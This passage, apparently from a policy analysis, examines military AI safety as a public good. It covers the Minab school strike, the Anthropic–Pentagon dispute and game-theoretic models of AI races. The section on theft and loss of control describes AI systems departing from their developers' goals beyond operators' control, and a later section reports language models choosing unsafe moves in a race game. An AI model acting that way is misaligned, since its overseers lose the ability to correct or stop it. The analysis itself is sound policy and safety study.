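The parts overlap. A system that recognises a school protects foreign civilians and also keeps its owner from wasting a missile, and a testing method may help with every other entry in the table. The classification also depends on the weapon, since a mistake by a short-range drone is unlikely to threaten the whole world.

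### Civilians on the other side

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and cited grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

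*Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that the US military used AI more extensively in this war than in any before it. One of the systems was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven collects and analyses data from many sources and recommends possible operations. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

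In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) recounts a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. These officials pointed to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, because the officials named reliance on AI as one of several causes. A computer that works from old intelligence can also recommend the wrong building even when its software has no fault.

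The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them on 26 November (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The public therefore does not know what Maven displayed, which data it used or how carefully anyone checked its recommendation.

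Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is only his opinion, and even if he is right, the AI could have made a serious error. In 2003, soldiers also approved the shot at the Tornado, relying on a false classification.

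Whatever the cause, the incentives differ from those in the Patriot case. An extra hour checking a target delays the attacker and may lose it the advantage of surprise. If the attacker skips the check and is wrong, people in Minab bear nearly all the loss. The attacker still has some reason to be careful, since unlawful strikes damage its reputation and can expose its officers to prosecution. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and used more AI to verify intelligence, though the US military had not officially accepted responsibility.

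There is little evidence so far that AI reduces civilian deaths, though it could in principle do so by noticing what tired analysts miss. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, with no sign that AI had reduced it. The number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed at the same time, so the increase does not show that AI caused the harm. But it does count against the claim that AI targeting protects civilians without further effort.

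Protecting the people of Minab was not a global public good. An army can spare one town and bomb the next, so the benefit is excludable, and most of it goes to the people who would otherwise have died. People elsewhere may be distressed by the deaths, but Anomaly's objection to counting distress applies here too. A rule that every army keeps comes closer to a global public good, because it protects civilians in all countries, including those of the states that restrain themselves. An army may still break the rule when it expects to win quickly and has little fear of retaliation against its own civilians.

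### Accidents that start wars

A naval drone might mistake a foreign ship's turn for the start of an attack and open fire. Both governments would probably want to avoid the war that could follow, so making the drone safer protects the other state as well as its owner. The owner gains a great deal by preventing such an accident, so it will pay for some prevention by itself. But it will pay too little if it ignores the harm the war would do to its rival, their neighbours and their trading partners.

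Each state adds its own chance of starting a war by mistake, and when these chances are small, the total risk is close to their sum. Suppose that nine careful states each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of starting one, and a tenth has a 2 per cent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 2.9 per cent a year. If the nine careful states eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 2 per cent. If the tenth became as careful as the others, the total would fall to about 1 per cent. Safety from accidental war is therefore a total-effort good, but when one state is far more careless than the rest, most of the possible reduction in risk comes from making that state more careful, as with a weakest-link good.

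An accident also has to provoke a response before it becomes a war. B can reduce the danger from A's mistakes by checking what happened before it retaliates, which is easier if the two have a way to talk. But a state that waits may lose ships or aircraft if the attack is real. Governments sometimes want their rivals to fear an accident. A state that wants to keep foreign ships out of disputed waters may find that a slightly unpredictable drone deters them better than a perfectly controlled one. Such a state would not make its drones as safe as possible, even if the extra safety were free.

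The stakes are highest in nuclear command. No government benefits from a launch based on a false alarm, and a large nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it. China and the United States reached an understanding in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This promise is a form of mutual restraint, and it should be fairly easy to keep because leaders have little wish to hand the decision to a machine. It is harder to keep for a state that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. That state may want an automatic system to guarantee retaliation, which would put its rivals at greater risk from a false alarm.

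A promise to keep humans in charge also leaves out much of what AI could do in nuclear command. Software might classify radar signals, estimate how many missiles are coming and rank the possible responses before a leader decides. A president with ten minutes to act would depend on that software much as the Patriot crew depended on theirs. Every nuclear state and its rivals would benefit if the software recognised false alarms more reliably. But improving its ability to find the other side's missile submarines would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate, and could tempt the rival to fire first in a crisis.

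### Theft, spread and loss of control

A stolen copy of an AI model works as well as the original. If five states hold equally dangerous models, a thief only needs to steal the least secure one, so security against theft is a weakest-link good. If one state's model is far more capable than the others, its security matters most. That state has a strong reason to pay for guards, encryption and background checks because it wants to protect its own advantage.

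Each rival state would like the other to keep its AI models from terrorists and criminals, but may also want to steal those models itself, and the same security measures guard against both kinds of theft. A state gains from its rival's security only if it fears a leak to others more than it values the chance to steal. This favours cooperation on narrow problems, such as keeping models from extremist groups, where neither government is the suspected thief.

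Exports are different because the owner chooses them. A state that sells armed drones earns money and influence, while the buyer's neighbours carry much of the risk. Just Security describes the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made attack drone that Libyan government forces used in the country's civil war. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that it had attacked retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that it acted autonomously. A single state's refusal to sell achieves little if buyers can get a similar weapon from another exporter.

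Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. A simple drone can do only limited damage because it soon runs out of fuel and carries a limited supply of explosives. A general-purpose model with access to military networks could do more, and might harm countries that had nothing to do with its deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as an undisputed fact that such models can depart from their developers' goals. The order adds that the danger grows when they act with little or no human supervision.

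A state has a strong reason to keep control of its own weapons, because it would probably be among the first victims if it lost control. But a state that considers this danger remote will spend little on preventing it, and the military advantage of acting faster gives it a reason not to examine the risk too closely. Preventing a failure that could spread is a weakest-link good, because careful developers remain exposed to the least careful one. Disagreement about the risk therefore matters as much for military AI as for civilian AI.

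### Tests and signals

Like other safety knowledge, a method for testing whether a targeting system confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles becomes a public good once someone publishes it. Finding a good method is a best-effort task, meaning that only one party has to succeed. The test results, however, reveal which weapons fail and under what conditions, and an enemy could use them to plan an attack.

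Testing methods can also improve weapons, a military example of the overlap between safety and capability that worries Blomquist and colleagues. A test that shows when an early-warning system raises false alarms mostly helps both sides, while one that measures how well a drone finds camouflaged tanks mostly helps the drone's owner. The rival's willingness to pay again distinguishes the two cases, which suggests that states should share methods selectively instead of treating all military AI testing as a common good.

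Signals and crisis channels involve less conflict. Two navies could agree on a radio message that marks a vessel as uncrewed, or on a telephone line for reporting that a drone has malfunctioned. Neither navy has much reason to use a different signal or line from the other's. Before the 2026 Trump–Xi summit, Chinese analysts told Wang they expected the two leaders to concentrate on broader matters of this sort, including channels for discussing military AI risks.

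The channel is a coordination good, but states may still have reason to lie over it. A government might claim that a deliberate attack was a software fault, and its rival would have trouble checking. A channel is most useful when both sides already want to avoid a war, because each then gains by convincing the other of the truth.

### Rules on human control

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects civilians and opposing soldiers from some machine errors. It also slows attacks, and it doesn't work when the operator loses contact with the weapon. According to Just Security, the V2U, a Russian drone that entered service in February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio contact. An army that requires human approval would lose the use of its drones under the same jamming, while an opponent without that rule could keep attacking with its own.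 Like other kinds of mutual restraint, the rule is therefore hard to sustain unless both sides follow it.

Armed forces nevertheless keep some control voluntarily. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Enemies can hack autonomous systems, and the systems can interact with their surroundings in unexpected ways. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do may not want to use it. This self-interested reason for restraint will weaken as the technology improves, but the interests of the people on the other side may not change.

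The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reissued in January of that year. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible. They must also follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and their rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, with some exemptions. The directive bans no particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters when it came out.

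On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update that directive by 3 September and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Its stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers, allies and partners if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. By July, a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

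Other states cannot rely on the directive as they could on a treaty, because the United States can change it without asking them. The US military is also organising to use more autonomy. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

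### When the supplier wants stricter limits than the buyer

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military was using the model.

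In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. Only the limit on autonomous warfare would directly protect people in other countries.

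Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude it from defence work.

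Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. It set aside one designation but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court reasoned that a supplier's power to change how a product works can be a risk even if the supplier's motives are good.

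Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover a supplier that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

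Both sides could say they wanted a dependable system. Anthropic worried that the model would make mistakes, while the Pentagon worried that its supplier might make the model stop working during an operation. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. That is a serious concern for an army, but the army may still give too little weight to errors that harm foreign civilians. A supplier's limit could protect those civilians when the buyer's own interest does not.

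A single supplier can do little, however, if the buyer can find another. Limits of this kind are a form of mutual restraint among companies, and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows how easily that restraint can fail. If nine companies refuse to provide a model for autonomous weapons and a tenth agrees, the weapons may still go into service, perhaps with a less reliable model. The nine would then have lost the contract without making anyone safer.

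### Does military demand lower civilian safety standards?

Military AI could also affect people far from any battlefield if armed forces accept weaker safety standards and those standards spread. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this is happening. Engineers have long assessed nuclear plants and weapons against limits on acceptable risk. One proposal for nuclear power set an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882, engineers should eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest to an acceptable level.

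No public body has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have filled the gap with their own looser ideas of safety, and have used fear of an arms race with China to justify deploying systems that would be rejected under older methods. Because military and civilian engineers borrow each other's standards, Khlaaf and Myers West expect lower standards in one field to influence the other. A country that buys American medical or industrial AI could then get less safe products because the American military adopted AI too hastily.

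Defenders of the Pentagon can point to its official position, reported in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, that all weapons undergo extensive testing and most autonomous weapons need an additional senior review. Few civilian products face anything similar. The Patriot case also suggests that soldiers have good reason to demand reliable equipment, because their lives depend on it. If military buyers paid for better ways to test AI, civilian users might also benefit.

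The Anthropic dispute supports part of each argument. Anthropic sought a stricter limit than the Pentagon would accept, which fits the claim that military demand pushes standards down but not the claim that AI companies always favour looser ones. The version of Claude built for national security also had weaker safeguards than the commercial version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial safeguards could sometimes intervene when they detected harmful activity, while the government model's monitoring could only record risk scores that Anthropic could not see. But the commercial version kept its safeguards, so the lower standard did not spread to civilian users in this case.

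The Pentagon's strict rules also cover less than they appear to. Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons that select and attack targets, whereas Maven recommends targets and leaves the attack to people and other weapons. Under the directive's 2023 definition, a drone that chose its own target would normally need a senior review before it entered service, but the definition would not trigger that review for a system that recommended a thousand targets for people to approve. CSIS proposes a new definition that would treat such software as a weapon system.

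## Do models of technology races predict too little safety?

Most models of technology races do predict too little safety, but usually for a different reason than free-riding. A free-riding state cuts its own safety effort because it benefits from the care other states take, while a racing state cuts its effort because others are careless and it fears they will finish first. Some states may do both, but a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

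### Why racing is not free-riding

Suppose State B starts testing every new military AI system for six months before using it, and publishes its test methods. If State A is free-riding, it will copy the methods and spend less on developing its own. If State A is racing B, it can now test for longer too without falling behind, because B has slowed down, although it may be tempted to use the six months to get ahead.

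Money can solve free-riding, because if one rich state pays for the test methods, everyone has them, as with the polio vaccine. In a race, safety also takes time, and a donor who pays for a state's testers cannot give back the months spent testing. To slow down, a racing state needs to know that its rivals will too, or it needs to have less to gain from winning. One state's caution can even do harm if it lets a careless rival win.

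At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these remarks as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. A free-rider, by contrast, would prefer to carry on while the others paused. However, the remarks don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

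### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

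A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to *µ*, so skill matters more when *µ* is larger. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom makes up for a lack of skill if *µ* is 5, but always does if *µ* is 0.5.

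In this model, if every team chose complete safety, the most capable team would still win and there would be no disasters. Any risk of disaster therefore comes from teams choosing too little safety.

Take five teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, none of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. One team considers lowering its safety by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ *µ*, or 0.005. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, which here is simply *s*, so the team gains 0.005 × *s*. But the cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely if the team wins, which it does one time in five, so it loses 0.002. The gain equals the loss when *s* is 0.4. Above that level every team gains by cutting safety, and below it every team gains by adding some. All five settle at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. For *n* teams the rule is

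*s = µ ÷ (e × n)*, up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, the rule gives *s* = 1, or complete safety. Even bitter rivals can be careful if there are few of them and skill matters enough.

The result changes if the teams know more. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to *µ* = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
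|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it can't win otherwise. A strong team can take precautions and still expect to win, so disasters happen mostly when all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which is just low enough that the second team would not gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The danger is therefore greatest when the top two teams are close, and they are usually closer when there are more teams.

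Extra rivals and extra knowledge do not always raise the risk. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because a weak team is then less likely to win. If *µ* and enmity are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 67 per cent when they know each other's capability and 78 per cent when each knows only its own.

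The model's weakest assumption is that the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a small lead may count for little.

### When small leads decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck and applied the model to two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. A disaster harms both states equally. Each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety, but better performance now only makes winning more likely. If State A's performance exceeds State B's by *d*, the chance that A wins is

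*1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × d))*,

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, A wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Dropping a precaution may win a decisive race for a state, but it adds almost nothing to the state's chance of winning a race that is close to a lottery. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states know only their own capabilities or none at all. When capabilities are public, a perfectly decisive race is still riskier than one close to a lottery, but in simulations the risk falls slightly once decisiveness (*m*) is above about 20.

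Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If states discover that they are far apart, both can be careful because the one behind has little hope of winning, but if they discover that they are nearly level, they cut safety sharply. In the main simulation, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6 and riskier above that. At an *m* of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

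Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned how few the Soviet Union had, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Public knowledge of that gap might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 started the space race by showing two nearly equal rivals how close they were. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own because they were unaware of how far behind they were.

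These cases show that beliefs about a rival can speed up a race, but they provide less evidence about safety. A country can build missiles quickly without building them carelessly, and the study does not compare accident rates. Three or four chosen cases also cannot show how often the pattern holds.

The same study shows how racing and free-riding can combine. In its basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states test dangerous prototypes during the race, however, the loser's carelessness matters too. Each state controls only part of the total risk, and some of the benefit of its care goes to its rival, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a public-good effect. Suppose enmity is at its maximum, neither state knows its capability, and the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety. Each then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety counted,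 unless the race is so mild that both would be fully careful anyway. Stopping free-riding would remove this extra loss but not the pressure of the race.

If one state is less concerned about a disaster than the other, both become less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to be less concerned, and in their model a democracy takes more risks against a reckless autocracy than against another democracy. A free-rider would take fewer risks when its partner was careless, because it would have to do more of the safety work itself.

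### Can a shared catastrophe stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026), first circulated in December 2025, argues that rivals may not hold back even when the potential disaster is terrible. In its model, two players, either states or companies, each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy wins almost everything, but if the system escapes control, both are ruined.

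As a simplified example, suppose two players are racing to deploy a system that, if it succeeds, is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Whoever deploys it, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. A player that goes first can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −20. Going first is better by 8, and would still be better by 8 if each player stood to lose 1,000, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way. Both players would prefer that nobody deploy, which is worth 0 to each.

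Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. One remedy is liability that falls only on the player that deploys, because it does not cancel out. In Tan's two-player model, this liability must equal both players' combined losses. Another remedy is to share the prize. If the winner in the example had to give the loser half, each player's expected payoff would be −16 whether it went first or second, so neither would have a reason to hurry. Companies could face liability in a national court, but no obvious court could impose it on a great power, so sharing the prize looks more practical between states.

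Tan's weakest assumption is that the winner takes almost the entire prize. The result also requires a rival that will deploy regardless of what the player does, so that waiting cannot prevent deployment. Tan contrasts this with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. In that model, the players choose before the race has begun, when holding back can still keep the other side from racing.

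### When would a state gain from a pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this more hopeful assumption to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose either to pause, which removes all risk, or to race, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe.

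Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. Racing against a state that pauses raises the chance to 82 per cent. With a catastrophe cost of 5, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these payoffs, with State A's before the comma:

| Catastrophe cost of 5 | B pauses | B races |
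|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| **A races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This is an assurance game, so each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race whatever each expects the other to do. If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. A smaller prize makes pausing easier, and with *W* at 0.7 the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

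Now suppose the states are unequal, and one has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time if both pause. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the state behind races, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Mutual trust would not prevent it, since the state behind prefers to race even when it is sure the leader will pause.

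The weakest assumption is that a mutual pause removes all risk even though, in the formulas, one of the states still builds superintelligence afterward. This is closer to perfectly careful development than to a ban. If a pause reduced the risk without removing it, or merely postponed the race, a state would gain less by pausing. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but their examples of government action come mainly from 2023 and 2024 and include the Biden executive order that the Trump administration has since revoked.

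### Watching a rival slow down

In the models so far, each player chooses only once or decides only when to deploy, but real rivals can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* studies two firms that develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. When the risk is high enough compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

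If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though never earlier than a firm with no competitor would. If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay, the first to stop may fall behind before its rival responds, and racing until disaster can become a stable outcome. Free-riding also returns here, because each firm would like the other to stop first.

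The outcome also depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be reckless and never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. When trust is moderate, either immediate stopping or endless racing can be stable. Faster detection does not always help at moderate levels of trust, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. The assumption that a firm can never restart is hard to apply to armed forces, which can revive a cancelled programme.

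Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dropped that assumption two months later in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two profit-seeking firms could do this without government help. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety.

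A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant rate *λ* whenever AI is ahead of safety. There are then three possibilities for firms that start level with each other and with safety:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both pacing and racing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
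- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If *g*, the rate at which safety research advances, is 0.9 instead, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep pace with safety then give up little growth. Between the limits, the outcome depends on expectations, and this range is wider when a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more.

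Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. If a company can use a new model internally for months before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival's response will not erase. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators track companies' unreleased models.

This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning how strong a rival is can reveal that the race is close, which tempts both sides to cut corners, whereas learning what a rival is doing lets a player punish cheating and reward restraint. For military AI, this suggests that inspectors should look for signs that a state has broken its promise while revealing as little as possible about its overall strength. That may be difficult, because the same computers and test results can show both.

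The weakest assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is that safety improves at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. No firm in the model pays for safety research, so free-riding on it is impossible. If the firms had to fund it, each might leave it to the other, in which case *g* would fall and racing would become harder to prevent. The firms in the model also care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might apply to the United States and China, but governments also value security and prestige, and they would lose more than income in a disaster.

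### What happens when people play the game?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a race experiment with 341 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the points.

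A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The experiment was originally designed to compare maximums of 60 and 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

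The rules may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. Even with the 90 per cent maximum, that choice creates only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. With the 60 per cent maximum, the player can expect about 103. Both scores are well above the 59 points expected from always playing Safe.

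Fernández Domingos and Han later added a version with a 10 per cent maximum, in which behaviour did differ. According to a figure caption in their paper, Unsafe play was less common in this version than in the others, but the test statistics and discussion imply that it was more common.

The clearest finding came from an unplanned analysis. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This is consistent with racing, but it does not prove that one choice caused the next. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those ahead only in some situations, and that result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

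In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for three Google Gemini models. Individual people differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most of the models did.

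These rates are weak evidence of how cautious the models are in general, because telling a model to act as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model can also make plausible moves without keeping track of the race. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model, answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of those that required it to update the state of the race.

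Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither showed the steady rise in risk that Armstrong and colleagues predict in most races as rivals are added. The experiment is not a fair test of their model, though, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

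Neither experiment is much of a guide to what states would do. The players were individuals making quick choices for points, while governments have advisers, allies, voters and years to negotiate. Players could not talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the winner, so safety in this game was not a public good. The experiments can therefore show how people respond to a careless rival, but not whether they would free-ride on a careful one. They do show that people can cut corners in a race even when a setback would hurt only them.

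### How much depends on the prize

In nearly all these models, players are more careful when losing is less painful. In most, a player's caution also depends on what it expects from its rivals, and a race can lead to more risk than the players would choose together. The models differ on whether fear of disaster can hold the race back, and much of that difference comes from their assumptions about the prize.

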